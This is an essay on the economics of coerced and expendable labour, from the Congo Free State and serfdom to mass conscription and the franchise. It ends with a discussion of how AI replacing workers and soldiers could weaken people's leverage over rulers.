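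A company had no money invested in the collectors, and when one died, his neighbours still owed rubber. It did need enough people alive for next year's harvest. But many of the European agents who ran the posts earned commission on rubber and expected to go home within a few years, so they often had little reason to care about next year's harvest.

Nobody knows how many people died in the Congo Free State, because there was no reliable census. Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) popularized an estimate that the population fell by about half, or ten million, but other estimates are far lower, some little more than a million. All of them measure a fall in population, which includes deaths from epidemics and births that never happened, so even the lowest isn't a count of people worked to death.

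### Free men at Hawks Nest

The workers at Hawks Nest, West Virginia, were free, paid laborers. In 1930 and 1931, a contractor for a Union Carbide subsidiary dug a tunnel about three miles long to carry river water to a power station. Much of the rock was almost pure silica, and breathing silica dust causes silicosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. Wet drilling keeps the dust down, but crews often drilled dry because it was faster, and they worked without masks. Witnesses later said that company engineers wore masks when they visited, which, if true, means that somebody knew the danger.

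About 3,000 men worked underground in the Hawk's Nest tunnel, most of them Black migrants from the South. Martin Cherniack, a physician, estimated in *The Hawk's Nest Incident* (1986) that at least 764 died, or about one in four. A marker at the site lists 109 admitted deaths, and a congressional inquiry in 1936 heard a figure of 476.

The men could quit, but during the Depression the alternative was often no job at all. The contractor could replace anyone who collapsed from the crowd looking for work, without paying a purchase price or a lease fee. Silicosis also kills slowly, so many men died after they had left, when their deaths no longer interrupted the drilling. If employers don't have to pay for injuries, working a free worker to death can cost them less than doing the same to an enslaved one.

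### Was it rational for Nazi Germany?

About 13 million foreigners worked in Germany during the Second World War, most of them by force. The regime got them through conquest, by using prisoners of war, rounding up civilians in occupied countries and hiring out concentration camp inmates. Yet it killed workers when it badly needed them. About two million Soviet prisoners of war had died by February 1942, mostly from hunger, cold and disease. That month Werner Mansfeld, a senior labour official, complained that only 1.1 million of 3.9 million Soviet prisoners were left.

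Starving workers is wasteful even for an employer who cares only about output. Suppose he has 6,000 calories of food a day to hand out, and a person needs 1,500 to stay alive. If he divides the food among four people, none of them has any energy left for work. If he feeds only two, each has 1,500 calories left for work. An official who has already decided that some lives don't count can use this arithmetic to justify letting the other two starve. Götz Aly and Susanne Heim's *Architects of Annihilation* traces how German planners treated whole populations in the East as surplus mouths to feed.

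Some of the regime's treatment of prisoners does fit the cost of replacing them. The SS, which ran the concentration camps, rented prisoners to firms by the day, which put the firms in the same position as Alabama's coal companies. About 60,000 prisoners passed through Mittelbau-Dora, the camp that built the V-2 rocket, and about 20,000 died. Jens-Christian Wagner's history of the camp, *Produktion des Todes* (2001), finds that the men digging tunnels, whom the SS could easily replace, fared far worse than the skilled men who assembled rockets. When Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, wanted more labour for arms production, he ordered the camps to reduce deaths. By the SS's figures, which exclude people it gassed on arrival, monthly mortality fell from about 10 percent in December 1942 to about 2 percent the following August.

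The Nazi regime usually put its ideological aim of killing Jews ahead of its need for their labour. Ulrich Herbert, in *Labour and Extermination* (1993), argues that economic interests could delay or modify the killing but seldom took priority over it. Christopher Browning, in *Nazi Policy, Jewish Workers, German Killers* (2000), describes how superiors overruled local officials who wanted to keep Jewish workers alive. On 3 and 4 November 1943, the SS shot about 42,000 Jews in the Lublin district, most of them forced labourers and many making goods for the German war effort. The massacre also had a security motive, because the SS feared revolts after uprisings elsewhere, but a regime trying to get the most out of its workers would not have shot the people in its own workshops.

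### What replacement cost leaves out

Replacement cost explains well why the same employer treated some workers worse than others, and why Jamaican planters had more reason to feed infants once slave ships stopped arriving. It doesn't explain why those particular people could be worked to death. Racism determined who had to do the deadly work. Barbados's slave code of 1661 called Africans "brutish" and declared them unfit for English law, which left them with almost no legal protection. In Texas, where only half the prisoners were Black, the state sent Black convicts to the sugar plantations and gave white and Latino convicts less dangerous work. A lessee lost no capital when any of these convicts died, so capital can't explain the difference.

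The rule that a decision-maker sacrifices a life when B > R + P also assumes that he does not want the person dead. The men who ordered the Lublin shootings wanted those workers dead, so making the workers more productive or harder to replace would at best have delayed their deaths.

Even owners who had good reason to protect their workers depended on others to do it. *Thoughts on the Necessity of Improving the Condition of the Slaves*, an abolitionist tract, complains that owners living in England sent orders for better treatment that nobody on their estates carried out. In 1780 Caesar, an enslaved driver on the Rozelle estate in Jamaica, dictated a letter to his owner in Scotland, who filed it as coming from "a runaway Negro". Caesar had pushed idle workers to work harder, which offended a white carpenter, and the overseer gave him 200 lashes, then 200 more, and burned down his house. Caesar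 was a skilled man doing what his owner presumably wanted, and the overseer was ruining him at the owner's expense.

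## Does a shortage of people protect them?

The Black Death of 1346–53 killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people and left the survivors with more land than they could work. Many peasants were serfs, who owed their lord labour or other dues and couldn't leave his estate without permission. In western Europe serfdom faded over the following generations, and many historians attribute much of this decline to the shortage of workers. In eastern Europe lords were short of workers too, but they tightened their control over the peasants, a change historians call the second serfdom.

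A shortage of people raises R, the cost of replacing a worker who dies, so his master has more reason to keep him alive. It also gives the master more reason to stop him from leaving, but the rule B > R + P doesn't cover that effect.

### Why lords bound scarce peasants

The economist Evsey Domar thought that a shortage of people made serfdom worth imposing. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that land is free and a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on it. A landowner must pay the family 100 sacks to hire it, because otherwise it would farm for itself, so he earns nothing. If the law stops the family from leaving, he can give it the 60 sacks it needs to live and keep 40. On crowded land, where one more family adds only 65 sacks to the harvest, a free family will work for about 65. Binding that family would gain the landowner only 5 sacks, and he can live on rent from his land instead.

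*The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969) concludes that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three. The American North had free land and free farmers, so it had no large class of landowners who didn't work. By about 1300 western Europe had little free land left, and its landowners could live on rents while serfdom declined.

Russia kept its free land and its landlords, but its peasants went from being free before 1550 to being serfs a hundred years later, partly because the state needed them to support its army. From the second half of the fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars that it couldn't pay for out of taxes, so it gave its soldiers estates to live off. An estate was worth little without peasants, and many peasants were leaving for better soil along the Volga, which Russia began to conquer in 1552. Powerful landowners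 lured others away with privileges and protection. The soldiers wanted the government to stop peasants from moving, and it gradually did.

Later writers often credit Domar with tracing the second serfdom to the Black Death, but his account of Russia begins a century after the plague and rests on war, conquest and migration. He admits his model doesn't explain why serfdom failed to return in England. Free land leads to serfdom only where a government is willing to bind people, and he doesn't try to explain when governments are willing. He suggests that English landowners couldn't agree on what to ask for, since those who had lost the most peasants hoped to attract peasants from other estates. He also wonders whether landowners switched to sheep, which need few workers, but English wool exports fell by 27 percent between 1350 and 1400.

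### Somewhere else to go

The opposing argument starts from the worker's outside option, which is his best alternative if he leaves or escapes. Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021), in *Was Domar Right?*, trace it to the historian Michael Postan. Before the Black Death, people were plentiful and an English serf had nowhere else to go, so lords could demand more. After it, a serf could find an empty farm or a job in a town workshop, so his lord had to offer him better terms or lose him.

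In 1976 another historian, Robert Brenner, rejected both arguments. The same shortage had weakened serfdom in some countries and strengthened it in others, so he thought the number of workers couldn't explain the difference and proposed class struggle instead.

### Wages and guns

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which a shortage can do either. An employer chooses an amount of force, g, and pays for it. Force here covers armed guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and anything else that makes leaving costly. At the same time he offers the worker a wage w if the work succeeds and a punishment p if it fails. A worker who refuses suffers g on the way out and then gets his outside option, ū. If he accepts, he chooses his effort, a, which is also the probability that the work succeeds, and that effort costs him c(a). He accepts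 when

a·w − (1 − a)·p − c(a) ≥ ū − g

The left side is what the worker can expect if he stays, and the right side is what he gets by leaving. Force helps the employer by reducing the right side, so the worker accepts terms he would otherwise refuse.

Each extra unit of force lets the employer cut the wage for success by one unit. He pays that wage only when the work succeeds, so the unit saves him 0.5 on average if the worker succeeds half the time and 0.9 if he succeeds nine times in ten. An employer who wants more effort therefore buys more force. More force also leads him to want more effort, because he pays less for each success. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the worker always loses from the use of force, and loses more than the employer gains.

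A success yields x units of output, which sell at a price P. In the model, the price and the worker's outside option, ū, enter the employer's profit only through the term a(Px − ū), where a is the worker's effort. Their effect therefore depends on the gap between the value of a success and the outside option. If the price rises, the employer wants more effort and uses more force. If the outside option improves, effort costs him more, so he seeks less of it and uses less force. A serf with a better outside option thus gains both from the option itself and from the lighter force, although one might have expected the lord to post more guards around him.

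A shortage of workers affects both sides of the gap. Fewer workers produce less, so the price rises, but wages outside the coercive estates rise too. Let L be the number of workers on those estates, Q the average output of each, and ũ(L) the wage outside. A small fall in L then increases force when

x·Q·P′(QL) < ũ′(L)

P′ and ũ′ are the slopes of the price and the outside wage, and both are negative, because more workers mean lower prices and lower wages. In words, scarcity brings more coercion if it raises the value of a success by more than it raises the outside wage, and less coercion if the outside wage rises by more. (The published condition leaves out the x, which makes no difference if each success yields one unit.)

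This gives Brenner's puzzle a possible answer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the plague greatly improved a runaway serf's options in the west. In the east, towns were few and weak, and western demand for grain kept up the price of what serfs produced. They call this explanation plausible but don't measure either effect. A runaway may also end up working for another coercive employer, so every lord who hires guards makes escape less attractive to his neighbours' serfs as well as his own.

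### Plague and serfdom in Estonia

Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, tested how a shortage of people affected Estonian manors after three plagues. The worst, in 1710–12, killed an estimated 57 percent of the population. Some manors lost nobody and others lost every serf, and losses differed widely even between neighbouring manors. Raster found that population density, distance to roads, livestock and other conditions before the plague didn't predict the deaths within a county. If the plague struck more or less at random, later differences in how much work lords demanded probably came from the shortage of people.

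Estonia is a useful case because written contracts set how many days a week each serf household had to work for its lord. Raster counts these days per haken, a unit of about six hectares of suitable land. In 1732 the average was about 27 days a week per haken, so a household with a quarter of a haken owed nearly seven days a week, shared among its members.

Across 460 manors, a loss of workers one standard deviation larger, a fairly typical gap between manors, was associated with 2.2 more days per haken a week, or 8 percent of the average. But people may have moved in after the plague, which would hide part of the loss. Raster therefore made a second estimate, for 391 manors, using only the part of the loss that recorded plague deaths could predict. It gives 5.3 more days, or 20 percent, but it is imprecise, and the data fit anything from almost no increase to about ten days. For the household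 with a quarter of a haken, the two estimates mean between half a day and a day and a third of extra work each week. The earlier plagues, of 1605–6 and 1657, show much smaller increases of about 0.2 and 0.5 days per haken. All these figures measure the rent on land, so they don't show how many hours each survivor worked.

Estonian serfs had poor outside options because the German-speaking nobility controlled access to the towns and cooperated in returning runaways, whom they could easily recognise by their language. Raster reports in the abstract that scarcity increased coercion more where outside options were lacking, although the 2023 version has no table showing this. After the abolition of serfdom in 1816–19, peasants could legally move, and those who did went, on average, to manors that demanded 2.3 fewer days per haken a week. Serfs would presumably have made similar moves earlier if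 they had been allowed to.

Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, offers a second test, this time without a plague. Klein and colleagues collected figures for 11,336 serf villages in 1757. To get closer to cause and effect, they took 5,199 villages with records from 1654 and used land per household in that year to predict land per household in 1757. In villages with little land per household, 10 percent more land went with almost 4 percent more forced human labour. The effect shrank as land per household rose, falling to about zero by the top twentieth of villages. When they included the work of draft animals, the effect was at least two and a half times as large. Their explanation is that draft animals are easier to see than people, so a lord could more easily check that the animals had turned up for work.

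Both studies support Domar, but only where peasants were already bound. Each compares estates within one serf society, so neither can explain why English lords failed to bind their peasants.

### What machines would do

Applying the Acemoglu–Wolitzky model to automation is this report's own inference. If machines begin to do the same work as coerced workers, the price of the goods, P, falls, which makes force less profitable. But machines also take jobs elsewhere, which lowers ū and makes force more profitable. Whether the use of force rises or falls depends on which of the two drops further. That depends partly on wages in the wider economy, and forecasts of wages under AGI differ widely.

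The table shows invented cases. Effort costs the worker −20 ln(1 − a), and force costs the employer g²/76. The last three columns are calculated from the model and rounded to whole numbers.

| Situation | Value of a success, Px | Outside option, ū | Gap, Px − ū | Force, g | What the worker is left with, ū − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 55 | 20 | 35 | 19 | 1 |
| Outside options fall further | 50 | 5 | 45 | 23 | −18 |
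| Prices fall further | 35 | 10 | 25 | 12 | −2 |
| Prices fall, outside options barely change | 49 | 19 | 30 | 16 | 3 |

Less coercion does not guarantee that the worker is better off. In the second row, he loses most of his alternatives and faces more force. In the third, force drops by more than a third, but he is still worse off than before because his outside option has fallen by 10 and the force by only 7. He is better off only in the last row, where machines have barely affected the jobs he could escape to.

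If the gap falls to 20 in this example, the employer stops using the worker. Nobody coerces him then, but he has only his outside option to live on, and machines may have reduced that to very little.

Other kinds of technology have clearer effects. Cameras and tracking software that make it cheaper to stop people from leaving lower the cost of force. At any given price and outside option, the employer then uses more force, gets more effort and leaves the worker worse off. At a given price, the employer also uses more force when a machine makes a worker more productive instead of replacing him. Domar's example is the cotton gin, which greatly increased the profits of American slavery.

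### Where the model stops

In the model, no worker dies, and the employer decides how hard to drive a worker and what to pay him, but not whether to feed him properly or treat his illness. The employer has at most one worker, so he never buys a replacement. More force therefore doesn't necessarily mean that workers are more expendable. A shortage can raise both R and the use of force. This may have happened in Jamaica after the slave trade ended in 1807, when planters had more reason to keep infants alive and perhaps also to drive adults harder.

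The model also assumes that employers don't compete to attract workers, on the grounds that most coerced workers were captured, tricked or born into their position. If employers could bid for one another's workers, as the Russian magnates did, a shortage would protect people better than the model implies. Each employer in the model also pays for his own use of force, whereas laws and courts helped Russian and Estonian landlords keep their serfs.

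The model fits soldiers least well. It applies most directly to private employers in work such as farming and mining. A conscript produces nothing that his army sells, so there is no price P to rise or fall when soldiers run short. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite an International Labour Organization estimate, published in 2009, of more than 12.3 million forced labourers worldwide. States coerced a fifth of them, largely into military service.

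## Did the need for soldiers and workers win people their rights?

When Russian landlords ran short of peasants, they got laws that stopped them from leaving. Many historians and political scientists think later rulers, who needed millions of soldiers and taxpayers, couldn't get enough from them by force and had to bargain. In return for service, people got votes, schools, pensions and higher taxes on the rich.

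The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote that "war made the state", meaning that rulers built tax offices and bureaucracies to pay for their wars. Their subjects resisted, and Tilly thought the courts and social services of late nineteenth-century Europe grew out of the resulting bargains. Stanislav Andreski, in *Military Organization and Society* (1954), proposed that inequality depends on the military participation ratio, the share of a population that its armed forces use. A king who had to arm his peasants could not ignore them the way he could if knights did all the fighting.

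John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth's *Forged Through Fire* (2016) argues that rulers' need for money also mattered. A ruler who hired mercenaries had to please only the people who paid for them, so early modern kings made concessions to merchants and landowners. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth think wide voting rights came with secure property when rulers needed both poor men's service and rich men's money. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that voters see steep taxes on the rich as fair when the state conscripts young men while the rich stay at home and profit from the war.

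### Railways and the mass army

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in the working paper that became *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), argue that rulers came to need so many soldiers mainly because of railways. Before railways, an army mostly ate what it found on the land it marched through. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Trains could keep bringing food, shells and more men to the same place, and the telegraph let generals command them. The three give less weight to a common explanation, the French Revolution, whose leaders declared in 1793 that the whole nation had a duty to defend France.

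They collected figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, counting each country only while it ranked as a great power. Army size covers troops that a national government commanded for use against foreign enemies, without reserves, colonial troops or police. Dividing it by population gives the mobilisation rate. These are the averages for years of war:

| Century | Average army | Share of population |
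|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew fivefold between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, but the share of the population serving in them hardly changed. The highest early figure, 19 percent for Sweden in 1632, is misleading because so many of Sweden's soldiers were hired foreigners.

They compared each country with itself before and after three dates to find out when the change came. After 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways, wartime armies were 2 million men larger on average and mobilisation was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, around the time cruise missiles became practical, armies were 1.2 million smaller and mobilisation was 2 points lower. The Revolution of 1789 made no measurable difference. Even in France, the army reached only 732,000 in 1794,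 twice its size in 1747, and mobilisation fell back to ordinary eighteenth-century levels within a year. In 1918 the French army was 6.6 times as large as Napoleon's at its peak.

Timing alone can't show that railways caused armies to grow, so Onorato and colleagues also compared army size with the length of each country's railways. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, or 32,000 to 35,000 after they allowed for population, income, literacy and democracy. States that wanted big armies might have built more railways, but governments that expected war tended to nationalise their railways instead, and usually built less new track afterwards. Britain's navy provides another comparison, because trains can't supply a fleet at sea. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by a little over 150 percent, while the army grew by 1,231 percent.

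The evidence on missiles is weaker. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and nuclear weapons already existed by then. The link between cruise missiles and smaller armies also disappears if both world wars are excluded, though the railway result mostly holds.

Railways were also associated with universal conscription, but not with conscription in general. Earlier systems of conscription let richer men avoid service, and in France a man could legally pay someone to serve in his place until 1872. Once the middle classes had to serve beside the peasants, families with more influence had a reason to care how the state treated its soldiers.

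### Why a bigger army might mean more schools

*Nation-Building, Nationalism, and Wars* (Alesina, Reich and Riboni, 2020) models how the need for soldiers can lead an elite to provide public goods such as roads, schools and hospitals. In the model, a small elite keeps any tax money it doesn't spend, so it provides no public goods in peacetime. In a war it could lose everything, and its chance of winning depends on how hard its soldiers fight. It can motivate them by promising a share of the plunder or by providing public goods, which they will fight to keep if they expect the enemy's to suit them less well.

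Soldiers have to divide plunder among themselves, whereas they can all use the same road. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a million coins spent on public goods is worth 5 coins to the average soldier and 10 to each of the 1,000 members of the elite, who live close to the best of them. The elite gets 10,000 coins' worth back, so the public goods really cost it 990,000. Giving every soldier 5 coins of plunder costs 250,000 for an army of 50,000 and 5 million for an army of a million. Below 198,000 soldiers the elite shares out plunder, and above that it builds roads. In general, public goods are the better buy when

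N ≥ (1 − θs) / (θ(1 − aΔ))

N is the number of soldiers, s is the number of people in the elite, and θ is the value of one coin's worth of public goods to someone living in the capital. Δ is the average citizen's distance from the capital, and a is how quickly that value falls with distance. Distance can also mean differences in language or religion, so a divided country needs a larger army before public goods are worth providing.

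The elite can shorten the distance by teaching everyone a common language and history, which makes the public goods more worth fighting for. It can also teach people to hate the enemy, as a substitute for providing public goods. The model predicts that a state will prefer hatred if it collects little tax or if the enemy provides much better services. A ruler can therefore need a huge army and still give his soldiers only propaganda.

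Some evidence supports the more generous version. The share of European government spending that went to defence, courts and police fell from 59.7 percent in 1850–70 to 30.5 percent in 1920–38, as spending shifted towards transport, schools and health. In 1917 David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, promised public housing and health reforms after the war. American areas that had received more welfare spending in the 1930s supported the Second World War more strongly. But voting rights spread over the same decades, so we can't tell from the budgets alone whether armies caused the shift. *Nation-Building and Education* (Alesina, Giuliano and Reich, 2021) finds that the threat of democracy gives rulers the strongest reason to set up mass primary schools. Rulers who expect to lose power to voters may want to use schooling to influence them first.

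### Why promises weren't enough

In the army model, the elite always keeps its promises. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, assume that it breaks them when it can. In their model, the poor can overthrow the rich only at certain moments, perhaps during an economic slump or after a military defeat. The rich can offer them money, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because they can then set taxes themselves.

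Suppose democracy would make the poor better off by 10 a year, and a revolution, after the destruction it causes, by 6. The rich offer 10 a year instead of votes, but will pay it only in years when the poor could revolt. If q is the chance of that in any future year, and people value each year a tenth less than the one before, the offer is worth 1 + 9q a year. If the poor could revolt in one year out of five, the offer is worth 2.8, which is less than the 6 from a revolution, so they would rather revolt and the rich have to give them the vote. If they could revolt in four years out of five, the offer is worth 8.2 and the rich can keep power by paying.

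Oddly, a well-organised working class may therefore be less likely to win the vote, because the rich can't risk ending their payments to it. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, got a welfare state early. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that their 2018 correction, *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*, concerns the proposition containing this result. I trust the general point about broken promises more than any exact cutoff.

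A government's fear of revolution is hard to measure, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions in other countries, which could frighten rulers and encourage their opponents at home. In Europe between 1820 and 1938, each additional revolutionary event was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75 percent higher odds of a major reform. Odds that much higher would turn a 5 percent chance of reform into about 8 percent. Unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain the result away.

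Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* cites 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. But it also quotes the objection that large demonstrations often produced no obvious reform.

People whose work nobody needs can still gain power by making a government fear revolution, whereas a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. The evidence that strikes won people the vote is also weaker than the evidence for fear of revolution. An earlier study by Wonik Kim linked strikes to wider voting rights in twelve western European countries, but Aidt and Jensen report that the link doesn't hold up after accounting for lasting differences between countries or for shocks that hit them all at once. The two kinds of power overlap in a conscript army, because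 a government that fears a revolt has to rely on soldiers who may be the rebels' brothers.

### Armies without votes, and votes without armies

Rulers could raise mass armies without granting equal votes, as Prussia did. It made military service universal in 1813, at least on paper. Yet from 1849 until 1918 it weighted votes by how much tax people paid, so a few rich men could have as much voting power as a whole district of workers.

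Dictators who needed soldiers sometimes offered their people benefits, but they didn't have to give them real votes. The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history without doing so. Peasants on collective farms supplied much of that army, but they had no general state pension until the mid-1960s, and most couldn't get the internal passport they needed to move freely until the 1970s. Nazi Germany promised its people the biggest welfare state in the world if they won the war. Japan's wartime government introduced health insurance, pensions and public housing. The richest 1 percent's share of income there fell from 19.9 percent in 1938 to 6.4 percent in 1945, though inflation and bombing contributed to the fall.

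Some countries widened the vote without a mass army. Britain did so in 1832, 1867 and 1884, when it relied on its navy and a fairly small volunteer army. It didn't introduce conscription until 1916. Income inequality in England and Wales also fell sharply between 1871 and 1901. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, though there was no major war effort to reward them for. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and competition between parties probably contributed, especially to votes for women.

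War service didn't reliably win people rights. More than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, and many who went home to the South couldn't vote until 1965. Britain's 1918 reform gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property test, which left out many of the young women who had filled shells in munitions factories.

Still, Aidt and Jensen find some evidence that war triggered voting reforms. A Project Syndicate commentary argues that both world wars led governments to extend the vote as a reward for sacrifice, and warns that autonomous weapons could undo that bargain. But the need for soldiers seems to explain wartime welfare and taxes better than it explains democracy.

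### After conscription

Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973. British public social spending still roughly doubled as a share of national income between 1960 and the 2010s. If governments had provided welfare only to get soldiers, they should have started cutting it when conscription ended.

Taxes on the rich, by contrast, fell. The top American income tax rate dropped from 91 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 1988, and Britain's top rate on earnings dropped from 83 percent in 1979 to 40 percent in 1988. This fits Scheve and Stasavage's fairness argument, because nobody could still justify high rates as the rich's share of the wartime sacrifice. But rates may also have fallen for other reasons, such as capital becoming easier to move abroad.

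Perhaps rights last once people have won them. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that nobody can take the vote back, because parties and voters would make that difficult. But the Nazis ended free elections in Germany in 1933. Even so, a pension creates millions of voters who will defend it, and no party in a rich democracy has had much success campaigning to abolish old-age pensions.

The other possibility is that governments still needed people, but as workers rather than soldiers. Income taxes and payroll contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue in rich countries, and schools and hospitals keep up the supply of people who pay them. On this view, governments had a stronger reason than conscription to look after their populations, and it remained after conscription ended.

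The treatment of pensioners helps a little in deciding between these explanations. Pensioners do little paid work and no fighting, yet governments spend more on them than on almost anyone else, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But workers pay for the pensions, and they accept this partly because they expect to grow old. We can't tell from the history of welfare states since 1960 whether they would survive if most working-age people's labour were no longer needed either, because that hasn't happened in any of them. The closest examples are rentier states, which get their revenue from oil instead of taxes.

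### The price of being needed

The railways that made soldiers' cooperation so valuable also let armies lose soldiers by the million and keep fighting. An army of Napoleon's time that lost 100,000 men might have had to go home, but in 1916 trains could bring new divisions to the Somme to replace those lost. In the rule B > R + P, conscription and railways lowered R, the cost of replacing a dead soldier, while voting rights were supposed to raise P, the penalty for losing him.

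Voting rights may also have made it easier for states to recruit soldiers. Onorato and colleagues find that democracies at war mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their populations than other great powers, after allowing for railways and wealth. This is a large difference, since the twentieth-century average was 3.4 percent. People may fight more willingly for a state they have some say in, though it isn't clear that this benefits them as well as the state.

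Voters sometimes refused conscription, as Australians did in referendums in 1916 and 1917. Australia kept relying on volunteers, but about 60,000 of them died in the war.

In Britain, voters couldn't punish the government at a general election until the First World War was over. About two in five adult men couldn't vote when the war began, so many of the soldiers at the Somme had no say in choosing the government that sent them there. Men who could vote had to wait because Parliament kept postponing the general election that was due by early 1916. The act that gave nearly all adult men the vote passed in February 1918, and the election took place that December, a month after the fighting had stopped.

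## What happens if rulers no longer need soldiers or workers?

Rulers' need for soldiers and taxpayers gave people some leverage over them, though it doesn't fully explain how people got the vote. Two works from 2025 discuss what would happen if AI removed that need. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states and markets have served people tolerably well largely because they couldn't run without people. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of online essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares future governments to oil states. Both works are about people no longer being needed, which is different from being expendable.

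### Taxes, troops and officials

A government that relies on its people's taxes has a selfish reason to educate them. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that schooling a child costs 100,000 coins and raises her lifetime earnings by 400,000. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the treasury gets back 120,000. If AI does most of the work she might have done, and schooling raises her earnings by only 50,000, the treasury gets back 15,000, a net loss of 85,000. The government may still be rich from taxing AI companies, but that revenue doesn't depend on her schooling.

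Soldiers and police restrain a ruler in another way. Kulveit and colleagues note that a government can't do too much harm to the population its security forces come from, because those forces may overthrow it or let others do so. They can also refuse orders. In February 1917 soldiers in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, fired on demonstrators one day and mutinied the next, and the Tsar abdicated within the week. Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons would remove the restraint that comes from soldiers having relatives among the people they are ordered to shoot.

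AI surveillance may also help rulers stop crowds from gathering. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people and used well over 100,000 informants to watch a population of 16 million. Software can now do much of that watching. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum essay, cites a 2019 count in which at least 75 of 176 countries used AI surveillance, 64 of them with facial recognition. Many of those countries are democracies, so the count measures how far the tools have spread, not how many governments use them against opponents.

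The same essay concedes that robot forces would still need maintenance, supplies and organisation. Some people could therefore still refuse, but there would be far fewer of them, and a ruler could afford to pay a few thousand technicians very well. Designers could also build machines that refuse some orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) recommends that military AI follow the law instead of being loyal to one leader, but a ruler who wants obedient machines has a strong reason to reject that design.

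Human officials apply rules with some judgement, and they can delay an order they find cruel. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists reasons a government would find AI officials attractive: they never tire, take no bribes, build no power base and raise no objections of conscience. Citizens would benefit from the honesty but lose the leniency of officials who choose to overlook a violation. If AI also drafts laws and decides cases, people may need AI just to find out what the rules are.

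Rulers could stop needing soldiers and workers without anyone planning it. Each ministry can adopt AI because it works better, and Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between states to speed up adoption.

### Losing influence and losing a living

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can struggle to meet basic needs even when the economy is rich.

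Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and people receive 60 of it in wages, which is about the American share. AI then multiplies output by ten, and people receive 120 through dividends and benefits. They are twice as rich, but they have suffered relative disempowerment, because their share has fallen from 60 percent to 12 and producers have much less reason to care what they want. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy until everything people buy costs four times as much, their 120 buys only what 30 used to, half of what they started with. If that no longer covers food and rent, the disempowerment is absolute, even though growth figures would be high in both cases.

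The terms mean something slightly different when applied to the state. Under relative disempowerment, elections continue, crime falls and services may improve, but politicians ask AI which laws to pass and protests achieve little. Under absolute disempowerment, the state acts to preserve itself and treats people as threats or nuisances to manage. A government could take away people's freedom in this way even if they were well fed.

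### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think states and companies care about people for two reasons, not out of kindness. People bring in taxes or profits, and they influence who holds power through votes or credible threats of revolt.

If AI can replace workers, governments get their money from AI companies and the firms that use AI, and employers get their output from machines, so neither gains anything by training people. A common objection is that customers will always want humans for some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well prefer a human teacher, but the state no longer has a reason to fund the school.

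When rulers gain less from people's work and military service, people also lose influence over who holds power. People without wages have little to bargain with, and strikes become less effective. Better surveillance and cheap armed drones make revolts easier to stop. At best, most people end up living on charity from the powerful. The loss of influence is less certain than the first step, because a vote doesn't depend on having a job.

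Drago and Laine expect the curse to be stronger with AI than with oil. An oil state still needs people to run most of its economy, its army and its offices, and it has to prepare for the day the oil runs out. AI could take over all of that work, and it keeps improving.

Competition among AI companies also weakens the comparison with oil. Oil states earn a lot because few places have oil, but AI companies might have to cut prices and spend their income on the next model to keep up with rivals. Most of the gains would then go to whoever uses AI, and rulers would not have a large AI income to live on. *The Intelligence Curse* assumes instead that a few companies and states will control the best systems. Even if that assumption is wrong, cheap AI would still replace workers, and lower prices would not help those left with no income.

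### What oil money has done

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country, mostly rich democracies, in 2022. By their figures, oil brings in about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's, and mining about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's. Norway and Congo depend on resources to almost the same degree, yet Norway ranks second in the world for human development, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Congo has also had decades of war and dictatorship, so a state's source of income is clearly only one influence on how its people live.

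*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023), which Drago and Laine quote at length, makes a closer comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109.

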